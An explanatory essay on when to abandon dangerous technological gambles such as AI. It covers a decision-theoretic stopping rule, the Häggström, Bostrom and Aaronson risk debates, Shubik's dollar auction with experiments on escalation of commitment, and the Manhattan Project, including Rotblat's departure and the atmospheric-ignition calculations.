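# Can a dangerous technological gamble be stopped once it has started?

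## How to judge whether to leave a gamble already under way

Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered microbes and artificial intelligence (AI), offer large benefits but also carry a chance, often an unknown one, of irreversible disaster. Governments, companies and laboratories more often face the decision about whether to pursue them part-way through, when they have spent money, rivals are at work and some people already rely on the results, although public debate tends to treat it as a decision made at the start. An exit means leaving a risky course at that later stage. Lock-in means that leaving is worse, or seems worse, than never starting would have been. Much of the difficulty is in telling real lock-in from apparent lock-in, which takes a little decision theory.

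In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) describes a family in a taxi approaching a canal as the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone on board. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to the head of an AI company about to release a stronger model. He thinks the company has the weaker case because nobody knows its probability of disaster, eight billion lives are at stake, and, unlike the driver, it hasn't asked the people it would put at risk.

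The story changes if the driver has already floored the accelerator when the passengers are asked. The jump is as dangerous as before, but declining it now means braking, which has risks of its own. The passengers should still say no if 200 metres of dry road remain, but they should let the driver jump if the car is ten metres from the edge, where braking is more likely than jumping to put it in the canal. They should ignore the petrol burnt on the run-up in both cases.

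### The stopping rule

Write p_c for the chance of catastrophe if one carries on, and p_e for the chance if one leaves (e for exit). L is the size of the loss, B the benefit that leaving gives up, and K the cost of leaving itself, such as broken contracts and idle plant. Carrying on is worth B − p_c × L. Leaving is worth −K − p_e × L. Leaving is better when its value is the higher of the two, which rearranges to:

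(p_c − p_e) × L > B + K

Past spending cancels out when we compare the value of continuing with the value of stopping, because the money is gone either way. It can matter only through what it has changed. If a reactor is nine-tenths built, for example, finishing it takes only a tenth of the total cost, so the benefit of finishing, minus the remaining bills, is larger than it was at the outset. Laboratory experiments have shown that people still count the money already spent when they decide whether to continue.

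Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, and leaving the gamble would mean a loss of 5, counting both the forgone benefit and the exit cost. Carrying on has a 20% chance of catastrophe. If everyone working on the technology stops, the chance falls to 2%, so leaving avoids an expected loss of 18, which is more than the 5 given up. If one party stops while its rivals continue, the chance falls only to 18%, so leaving avoids an expected loss of just 2, which is less than the 5 given up. The same gamble can therefore be worth leaving if everyone leaves, but not if one party leaves alone. Race models describe this pattern using payoffs for each side.

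With these numbers, leaving alone is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than five percentage points. It might do so if the party that leaves was in the lead, or if others follow. If the loss is larger, a smaller reduction is enough. At L = 1,000, the same two-point reduction is worth 20, so leaving alone is clearly better than staying. Without estimates of the risk reduction and the loss, it is therefore unclear how much weight to give the argument that rivals will carry on.

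The weak point is that developers of a new technology, unlike the taxi passengers, usually don't know the probabilities. In the 1940s, the physicists who asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere had to act on an argument they thought incomplete. Häggström would require developers to show before deployment that the risk is small.

### What to enter for the loss and the benefit

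Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not declare such a risk forbidden. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to strange conclusions (Pascal's wager is the classic case), and decision theorists still disagree about when the method is sound. His objection to AI doesn't depend on this method, because he puts the present risk in double-digit percentages.

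The decision to leave a gamble depends as much on the planner's attitude to risk as on how many people might die, so two people who agree on every fact about a technology could still disagree about whether to stop. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a society that weighs faster growth from advanced AI against a rising chance of extinction. Its results depend heavily on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. When risk aversion is above 1, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much growth AI adds. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the amount depends heavily on how much growth AI adds.

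The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for a high tolerance of risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing AI to dangerous heart surgery on a patient who would soon die without it, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work) might cure ageing. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The 1,400 figure assumes that everyone's mortality stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability x, launching would still lengthen the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

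In the stopping rule's terms, Bostrom assumes an enormous B. His result depends on the 1,400 years: if superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. It depends even more on whose lives are counted. Bostrom considers only people alive today and treats future generations separately. Häggström cites Bostrom's own earlier estimate, which Bostrom considered conservative, of 10^16 possible future people on this planet. Including them in L would give a very different answer. Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, using a value of 0.26 from health economics. This is a mild degree of caution, though it applies to years of life rather than consumption, so the two papers' figures aren't exactly comparable. The surgery argument is still right that leaving has its own p_e and B, which an advocate of stopping has to estimate.

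### Risks that add up

Dangerous projects usually involve more than one risky step. If each step carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 35 steps is 0.98^35, or about 49%, so catastrophe is slightly more likely than not over the whole series. Surviving the first 34 steps doesn't make the 35th any safer.

When the risk is unknown, surviving so far is evidence that the gamble is safe, but weaker evidence than people tend to think. Someone who starts out thinking that a 2% risk at each step and no risk at all are equally likely should still see about a one in three chance that the 2% risk is real after 34 safe steps. This calculation assumes that the steps are alike. If each new version of a technology is more powerful than the last, a safe record with earlier versions is poor evidence that later ones will be safe.

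The same arithmetic applies to danger that accumulates month by month. Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that it hasn't happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) adds up the monthly hazards to get a total, H, and calculates the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has offered 1% a month as an example of a cap on the existential risk from each leading AI company. Four companies at that cap would raise H to 0.48 and the yearly probability to roughly 38%.

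In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in exchange for humanity learning the answers to all its greatest questions. Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk below which a person sees no good reason to halt AI development. Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2% for a forecast. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* and gave a separate forecast, which happened to match. He estimated a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity.

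The Faust parameter is a special case of the stopping rule. If leaving caused no losses and were perfectly safe, K and p_e would both be zero, and one should leave whenever p_c exceeds B/L. A parameter of 0.02 implies that the value of answering the great questions is a fiftieth of the loss from extinction. When leaving isn't perfectly safe, a limit on p_c alone can mislead. Someone with a 2% limit would leave a gamble with a 20% risk even if leaving reduced the risk only to 19.9%.

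Häggström warns of a different misuse. If the head of OpenAI may run a 2% risk of human extinction with one model, then the same reasoning allows the head of every other company to do so with every later model, and after a few dozen releases humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined risk of all releases. If that limit is 2% and there are 35 releases, each can carry a risk of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

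Suppose a gambler bets at even money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If she stakes everything on heads each round, her expected fortune grows by 20% a round, to about six times the starting sum after ten rounds. All of that average comes from the 0.6% chance of ten heads in a row, and in every other case she is broke. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out what share of the money to stake for the fastest long-run growth, which for this coin is a fifth. Kelly betting never puts the whole fortune on one toss, because a player with nothing left can't take the next bet, however good the odds. A player who cares only about the average should still stake everything every time, despite almost certain ruin.

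A gamble that risks extinction can't be limited by staking only part of what we have. Breaking the work into small steps doesn't help either if each step could still kill everyone, unless the risk shrinks fast enough from one step to the next. If the first step carries a 2% risk of extinction and the risk halves with each step after that, the total over an endless series stays just under 4%. A developer who plans to keep going needs some reason to believe the risk will fall like this.

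### Which risks favour delay

State risk grows the longer one stays in a given situation, while step risk comes from making a particular transition and depends little on how long one waits before it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and illustrates state risk with asteroids, since an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029 because the period is longer. Gan illustrates both risks with a climbing expedition, which faces one danger for each day spent high on the mountain and another for each stretch climbed.

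State risk is a reason to get out quickly, whether by going ahead or turning back. Step risk favours delay only if somebody uses the time to make the step safer. Suppose a step would carry a 20% risk today and 18% after a year of preparation, while the year of waiting carries a 0.5% risk. Waiting raises the chance of getting through safely from 80% to about 81.6%. Once another year of work would cut the step's risk by only 0.3 percentage points, waiting adds more danger than it removes, and it is better to take the step.

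AI involves both state risk, because a model already in use can do harm every month it runs, and step risk, because training a stronger one is a step into the unknown. Gan points out that a pause ends the step risk while it lasts but leaves the state risk of existing models in place. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and doesn't by itself make the steps safer. The gain from either comes from safety research done in the meantime. In Gan's numerical scenario, development at full speed has a 75% probability of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. If a laboratory first puts all its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) into safety research, and only then follows its original development path, the probability falls to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. The 8% figure assumes the lowest research productivity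 at which the plan can still keep its promised limits on monthly risk and delay. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan took the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the comparison shows how these factors interact and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

Some economists object to delay in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which a society is perfectly safe if it stops developing technology. Once a dangerous technology exists, a society that stops there remains exposed to it. Faster development can bring protective inventions sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they add that acceleration shortens the time spent at each technology level. Because that version of the argument concerns acceleration across all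 sectors at once, it is a good argument against freezing technology as a whole, but a much weaker one against leaving a single dangerous line of work while medicine and safety research continue.

Bostrom's timing model falls between the two positions. It often favors waiting, typically for months or a few years, even though he assumes an enormous benefit. The delay is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly, because there is little to gain from waiting if progress is very fast or almost absent. The most valuable pause comes late, once researchers have the finished system and can test it. This assumes that somebody will still be able to stop at that point.

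### Keeping the choice open

When a loss is irreversible, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of averages leaves out. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in a 1974 paper on developing natural areas. A developer who waits a year can still build then, but can't bring the wilderness back after building. If better information will be available next year, the freedom to use it has a value, which economists call option value, even to a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

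Suppose a technology would yield a benefit of 10 if it proves harmless and a loss of 100 if it proves harmful, and the chance of harm is 8%. Releasing it now has an expected value of 9.2 − 8 = 1.2. Suppose also that a year's study would show whether it is harmful, and that the delay would cause a loss of 1. A developer who waits would release the technology only if it is harmless, for an expected value of 9.2 − 1 = 8.2. Waiting is therefore better, even though releasing now has a positive expected value.

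Bostrom builds the same idea into a model of safety tests. The risk of the finished system is unknown at first, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut it by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so the tests catch very dangerous systems but can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even with such imprecise tests, the best plan is to launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures, rather than set a date in advance. Bostrom notes that the gain depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on a bad result.

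This argument for waiting has limits. A year of study that settles nothing loses 1 and gains nothing. Stopping can also destroy options if a team disperses and takes its skills with it. Still, it is usually possible to rebuild a team at some expense, while nobody can recall an escaped microbe.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge observed that changing course is easy early in a technology's life, when nobody can yet foresee the harm. By the time the harm is plain, factories, laws and daily habits have grown up around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. He advised preferring technologies and designs that remain easy to correct.

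In 2023 Aaronson argued for carrying on, noting that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. Until people learned more, he wrote, "we should hold our fire". That is reasonable if the evidence will come while control is still easy, which Collingridge doubted. Häggström adds that users kept finding unsuspected abilities in AI models many months after release, which gives some reason to distrust early evidence.

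Aaronson replies that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were preventing a disaster, but pushed the world towards fossil fuels and climate change. How much they contributed to nuclear power's decline is debatable. But his reply is fair, because the harm from giving up a technology can be as hard to foresee, and as slow to appear, as the harm from keeping it.

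### Reasons for lock-in and forms of exit

People inside a dangerous project who say that it can't be stopped tend to give one of four reasons, and each affects the stopping rule differently. The first is what they have already spent, which has no place in the rule. The second is a rival. If a hostile state or a careless competitor would press on, leaving lowers the risk only a little, and the party that leaves may also lose by coming second. The third is the belief that someone else will do it anyway, even if there is no particular rival. This amounts to claiming that p_e is practically equal to p_c whoever drops out, which is a factual claim and can be false. The fourth is dependence on the technology, which raises K and, in bad cases, makes an abrupt stop more dangerous than carrying on.

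Häggström's explanation of why AI companies continue overlaps with these. He also lists the belief that others will do it if we don't, along with each company's belief that it should get there first, a "we can handle it" culture, and short-term commercial incentives. The overconfidence in that culture is a mistaken estimate of p_c. With commercial incentives, the company's calculation differs from everyone else's because its shareholders collect much of B while the whole world bears L.

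The ways out differ in what they do to the two kinds of risk.

| Form of exit | What happens to the work | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | It ends, with no plan to resume. | No further step risk. State risk remains until someone dismantles what exists. |
| Pause (moratorium) | It halts until a date passes or a stated condition is met. | No step risk for the duration. State risk continues. |
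| Slowdown (pacing) | It continues at a deliberately lower speed. | The same steps, with more state risk between them. Worthwhile if the extra time makes the steps safer. |
| Limit | Some uses, quantities or levels of capability are off the table and the rest goes on. | Removes the worst steps, provided the line is in the right place. |
| Common control | Several parties own or supervise the work together. | Removes no step by itself, but weakens the motive to race. |

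A party can take most of these exits alone (unilateral restraint) or by agreement with its rivals. An agreement achieves the low p_e of a joint exit only if the parties keep it, so they need verification, a way to check on one another. They also need enough time to respond if one of them secretly resumes the forbidden work. Cheating is a smaller problem with a technology that takes ten years to give the cheat a decisive lead than with one that takes ten weeks.

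## The dollar auction: a game in which quitting always looks worse than one more bid

The economist Martin Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described an auction in which a dollar note goes to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay what they bid. If Ann has bid 10 cents and Ben wins with 25, Ben pays 25 cents for a dollar and Ann pays 10 cents for nothing. Nobody has to bid and nobody is in any danger, but once two people have bid, whoever is behind will lose money by leaving, which makes the game a simple model of lock-in.

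### From five cents to more than a dollar

Ann opens at 5 cents, hoping for a profit of 95 cents, and Ben answers with 10. Ann can now quit and lose her 5 cents, or bid 15 and make 85 cents if Ben gives up. She raises, and so does he. When Ben reaches 50 cents and Ann answers with 55, their bids add up to more than a dollar, so the auctioneer is sure of a profit. The auctioneer's profit gives neither of them a reason to stop, since each cares only about their own money.

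Later Ben bids a full dollar, with Ann at 95 cents. She can no longer make a profit, but she will lose 95 cents if she quits and only 5 cents if she bids $1.05 and wins. Once she bids $1.05, Ben will lose a dollar if he quits and only 10 cents if he bids $1.10 and wins. After every later bid, whoever has been outbid faces the same kind of choice.

| Ann's standing bid | Her next bid | Result if she quits | Result if the next bid wins | Gain from winning rather than quitting |
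|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.15 | −$0.05 | +$0.85 | $0.90 |
| $0.45 | $0.55 | −$0.45 | +$0.45 | $0.90 |
| $0.95 | $1.05 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 | $0.90 |
| $4.95 | $5.05 | −$4.95 | −$4.05 | $0.90 |

A raise that fails adds 10 cents to her loss. If p is the chance that Ben lets her new bid stand, then at the dollar mark raising is worth p × $1 − $1.05, while quitting is worth −$0.95. Raising is better whenever p is above 10%. *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps* (Costanza, 1984) gives the general rule that a bidder should raise if p is greater than the increase over her own last bid, divided by the prize. This threshold doesn't depend on how high the bidding has gone, so a bidder who accepts a 10% chance at 15 cents should also accept it at five dollars.

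### What people do when they play

Shubik tried the game on people at parties. In passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), he advised a large crowd and high spirits, and wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon". The psychologist Allan Teger ran many versions in laboratories and classrooms for his book *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980). Costanza, who reviewed the book, writes that bids almost always went well over a dollar. Several people usually bid at first, but soon only two were left.

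Teger's bidders started for many different reasons, but these became much more alike as the price neared a dollar. They wanted to win back their money, save face, prove themselves the best or punish the other bidder for getting them into this. Each felt that the other was driving up the bids and must be crazy, without noticing that the other was in the same position. Expertise didn't help much. Undergraduates, graduate students and professors played about the same way, and experts on game theory were among those who bid more than a dollar at departmental seminars. Classes of trainee military officers cheered the bidders on, asked to play again and went past a dollar in two or three auctions in a row.

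These are mostly reports of demonstrations, and a lively party is hardly a neutral setting, so we can't infer from them how much an average group would pay. They do suggest that bidders are guided by something besides careful calculation. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) proved that in Shubik's original game, which has no limits on budgets, the auctioneer's expected takings never exceed the value of the prize in any equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone). Shubik had conjectured that they could. Rational bidders may sometimes pay four dollars for one, but they can't do so on average. If real bidders do so on average, they are overestimating the chance that the other will quit, or they want something other than the dollar.

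### The sunk-cost fallacy is a different mistake

The past spending that cancels out of the stopping rule is called a sunk cost, whether it was money, effort or reputation. Carrying on because of it is the sunk-cost fallacy, also called the Concorde fallacy after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding long after its commercial prospects had faded. In 1981 Jim Sasser, an American senator, defended a half-built canal, the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, by arguing that ending it so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested".

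The best-known experiment on this kind of persistence is Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Business students played an executive at a struggling company that was giving $10 million of research money to one of two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that somebody else had chosen it. They all then saw results for the next five years and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Among the 119 who had chosen for themselves, those whose division had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, compared with 46% from those whose division had done well. The pattern was weaker among students who hadn't made the first choice.

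Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, who report these figures in *Escalation Bias* (1993), point out that the students had too little information to know which division was the better investment. Staw therefore showed that people decided differently after their own failure, but not that they decided wrongly. Armstrong and his colleagues reran the experiment with advertising and product design in place of research, using 365 students in seven comparisons, and found little sign of the effect. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave a Polish translation of Staw's text to a sample 50% larger than his. They reported in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021) that participants put more money into whichever project was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it.

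Other attempts have given Staw more support. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people did react differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and lost money on it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found "partial support" for the original result. The effect is probably real in some conditions, but it is too unreliable to explain every project that goes on too long.

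Some behavior that looks like the sunk-cost fallacy may be sensible. In three experiments with 3,888 participants, reported in *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), observers entrusted 29% more money to people who stuck with a failing course than to people who dropped it. A manager who expects to be judged this way has a reason to persist, because doing so may earn trust later, even if it is bad for the company.

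The dollar auction can trap even people who ignore sunk costs. Suppose a newcomer takes over Ann's place at 95 cents, and Ann will pay the 95 cents whatever happens. The newcomer has spent nothing and has no pride to protect, but can still buy a chance at a dollar for another 10 cents. If there is a 20% chance that Ben will quit, the newcomer should raise. By contrast, someone who took over a half-built canal on the same terms would consider only whether the finished canal was worth the remaining bills, and might abandon it. Telling Ann to forget the 95 cents therefore doesn't help her, and it would be more useful to ask why she thinks Ben will quit, since he is making the same calculation about her. If he will answer every bid, she has no chance of winning and should quit at once.

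### An opening bid that ends the auction

Fifteen years after Shubik's paper, *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) showed that two rational bidders with limited money need not escalate. In its example, each player has $2.50, and both know it. Bids are multiples of five cents, the players can't make deals or threats, and a player who would do equally well by bidding or not bidding doesn't bid. The first player should open with 60 cents, and the other should not bid.

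The reasoning runs backwards from the end:

1. Nobody can top a bid of $2.50. A player will add up to 95 cents to a standing bid to be sure of the dollar, but not a full dollar, because that would gain nothing. So a player standing at $1.55 will always answer a higher bid by jumping to $2.50.
2. Suppose Ann stands at $1.55 and Ben is lower. Any ordinary raise by Ben will fail, and jumping to $2.50 himself would take at least another dollar. Ben should quit, so reaching $1.55 first is as good as winning.
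3. A player standing at 60 cents can reach $1.55 by adding 95 cents, and will do so if challenged. A rival who has bid nothing would have to spend $1.55 to get there first, which is too much for a dollar.

Ann therefore opens at 60 cents and makes a profit of 40 cents, while Ben loses nothing. If she had opened with 5 cents, Ben could have bid 60 and left her with no sensible reply. For other budgets, the right opening bid is what remains after subtracting 95 cents from the budget as many times as possible while leaving at least 5 cents.

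O'Neill concludes that the auction is "not innately a trap" and that it exploits some irrationality in the bidders. That is true of his version, but his solution is very sensitive to the bidders' budgets. The right opening bid is 95 cents if each bidder has $2.85, but 5 cents if each has $2.90. A bidder who misjudges the rival's budget by a nickel could therefore get the opening badly wrong, and rival governments and companies know each other's resources far less precisely than that.

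Wolfgang Leininger later showed, in 1989, that escalation can be an equilibrium if players may leave their decisions partly to chance, and Gabrielle Demange showed in 1992 that it may be part of the only stable equilibrium when players are unsure of each other's strength. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) summarises both results. For example, suppose budgets are unlimited, bids rise by five cents at a time, and whoever is behind quits with a probability of 10% at each turn. Raising and quitting are then equally good, so neither player can do better by changing strategy. After an opening bid of 5 cents, the auctioneer collects 95 cents on average. But about one auction in eight goes past a dollar (0.9^20 is roughly 12%), and a few go far beyond it, even though neither bidder has made a mistake.

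Spite can have the same effect with limited budgets. In *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues consider bidders who care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own profit. With $2.50 each, two such bidders would end at $2.50 and $1.50, paying a total of $4 for one dollar, within the range Shubik saw at parties. The paper also covers auctions that a player inherits partway through, as a new government inherits an arms race. Under O'Neill's assumptions, someone who takes over a bid of 55 cents against a rival's 60 should quit, because raising it to $1.55 would cost another full dollar. Someone who takes over 60 cents against 65 should jump to $1.55 and win, which leaves them 5 cents better off than quitting. The earlier spending matters here only because it has reduced what remains to be paid, and the stopping rule allows for that.

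### Ways out of the auction

Costanza thinks the only truly rational choice is not to enter. That is good advice for one person, but it can't be everyone's plan, because if everyone else stays out, you can buy the dollar for a nickel. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) shows formally that in the endless version of the game, it is not an equilibrium for both players to always stop. Players therefore need some kind of agreement to stay out together.

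Two bidders who understood the game could agree that one will bid 5 cents, the other will say nothing, and they will share the 95 cents. A deal is still worth making later in the auction. If Ann has bid 95 cents and Ben a dollar, stopping there and splitting the dollar would leave them with a combined loss of 95 cents, and each further raise would add 10 cents to it. But the deal has to be binding, because if Ben has promised to stop, Ann can take the whole dollar by bidding once more. Conversable Economist suggests backing the deal with a threat to jump straight to a dollar if the other bidder bids again, but carrying out the threat may be expensive, and the other bidder may not believe it. A deal is less likely to hold in a large crowd, since anyone left out of it can bid.

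An outsider could change the rules instead. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) quotes Shubik as noting that "no particular phenomenon occurs if an upper bound is introduced". Costanza proposes a tax on bids, as a model for a worldwide tax on new weapons. With a 50% tax on the new bid and none on the old one, Ann's move from 95 cents to $1.05 would bring her total cost to about $1.58, and she would need a 62.5% chance of success instead of 10%. If she already owed the tax on her 95 cents, the required chance would rise only to 15%. The outsider also needs power over both bidders, and Costanza doubts that a world government with such power over nuclear states could be set up.

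A bidder can also set a limit before the bidding starts. A private resolution to stop at 50 cents limits the loss to 50 cents if the bidder sticks to it, which is hard when another dime again looks like a good buy. Bringing only 50 cents, with no way to borrow, makes the limit more credible. If the rival knows this and has more money, the limited bidder should never bid, and the rival can win with a nickel. This avoids the escalation, but the limited bidder gives up the dollar, and somebody who sees the rival's victory as a disaster won't accept that.

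### When the loser isn't the only one who loses

The dollar auction differs from a dangerous technology in who bears the loss. In the auction, someone always gets the dollar, and each bidder can lose only their own bid. A catastrophe could ruin the winner, the loser and people who never took part. Suppose each new bid carried a 1% chance of a fire that would do $20 of damage to each person in the room. That would add 20 cents to the expected cost of Ann's next raise, so she would need a 30% chance of winning to justify it, or more if she allowed for the bids Ben might make in reply.

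Quitting also does more good in the auction than in a technological gamble, because the bidding ends as soon as one of the last two bidders gives up. If Ann stops developing a dangerous technology, Ben can carry on alone, and any disaster it causes may still harm her.

Costanza adds that bidders know what a dollar is worth, while states in an arms race are unsure of both the prize and the cost. He expects this uncertainty to make the trap worse for states, because they have more to misjudge. It could also help them stop, because a government that learns the prize is smaller than it thought has a reason to quit that a bidder for a dollar never has.

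## The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1946: a project that outlived its first purpose

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. By the end of 1944 its leaders had good evidence that Germany wasn't racing. That should have made everyone on the project reconsider whether to continue, but only one physicist is known to have left for that reason. The others finished the bomb, and the United States dropped it on Japan, whose own nuclear work had never worried the project's leaders.

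### How the German threat faded

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Germans had discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, in December 1938, and Germany still had some very good physicists. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence reports to go on. The warning also helped Compton's case for speeding up the American work. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and kept only a small research programme.

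The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while any evidence against it remained unexplained. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that America was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies to search German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have doubted this until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German scientists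 and their materials.

Groves had a point, because a bomb in Hitler's hands would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it mattered. But nobody could meet his standard of proof without occupying Germany, so in practice it ruled out stopping while the war in Europe lasted. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since he could use it to justify nearly anything. The United States also spent nearly all the money after the fear had peaked. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) puts American spending at $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three.

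### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He had joined because he believed the only way to stop Germany from using such a weapon was to be able to threaten retaliation. In a passage quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he wrote that he never envisaged using the bomb, "not even against the Germans".

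Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, that Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the accusation was false, and they let him go on condition that he told nobody why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, officially because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

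Rotblat's departure didn't slow the project. He was one physicist among thousands of staff and could hardly change the risk by leaving, so the stopping rule gives a weak case for one person to leave, at least counting only the direct effect. Leaving might have done more good if others had followed, but the condition that he stay silent made that much less likely.

The reason colleagues most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Finding out was a future benefit, so this wasn't a sunk-cost mistake, but the benefit went to a few hundred scientists while the danger fell on everyone. The same colleagues thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the first test. The test could show only whether the bomb worked, not whether a world with such bombs would be safe. It also came just three weeks before Hiroshima, which left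 little time to act on the result.

Others stayed because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. This is the best of the reasons because it replaces the lost benefit with one that could still be achieved. Ord accepts that many estimates of the deaths from an invasion were far higher than the toll of the bombings, which at Hiroshima alone was about 140,000 within five months. But he objects that invasion was the alternative only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender. Even if the scientists were right, their argument supports finishing only one or two bombs for one war. They planned to deal with the longer-term danger after the war, but by then several governments would know that such a bomb could work.

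Some scientists agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they spoke up. A person who leaves risks their own career, while almost all the benefit goes to other people, so someone can judge their own interests correctly and still contribute to a bad result. Rotblat thought that all these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

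Rotblat wrote this forty years later, from conversations rather than a survey. Wellerstein notes that Rotblat's biographer found other factors in his departure. Rotblat wasn't sure he would act differently in a similar war.

### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He was thinking of fusion, in which light nuclei join. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, but if the air is hot enough they collide hard enough to fuse. Two of them can turn into magnesium and helium and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times more than a molecule gives off in an ordinary fire. If that energy made the neighbouring nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world.

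Like any fire, a nuclear reaction in the air could spread only if it produced heat faster than it lost it. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that the hot nuclei would pass some of their energy to electrons, which would give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to that radiation, so the energy would escape instead of heating the next layer of air.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this argument in a secret Los Alamos report dated August 1946. They calculated the energy gained and lost at different temperatures and found that the loss was always greater. Where they had no data, they chose the most dangerous assumption, such as assuming that every collision between nitrogen nuclei produced fusion, though at lower energies most do not. Even then, the loss was about 1.6 times the gain at the worst point, just above 10 MeV, or more than 100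 billion degrees. A real explosion heats the air to a few million degrees.

They ended less confidently. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they couldn't exclude some more complicated form of burning. They wrote that the complexity of the argument and its lack of a good experimental basis "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". The report is dated thirteen months after the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, although Häggström cites this caveat as one the project had when it went ahead. Before the test, the physicists had an estimate by Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, and wartime calculations by Konopinski, but no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured this in the 1950s, with an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had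 assumed. Häggström's criticism still applies, because the evidence at the time of the test was thinner than he suggests.

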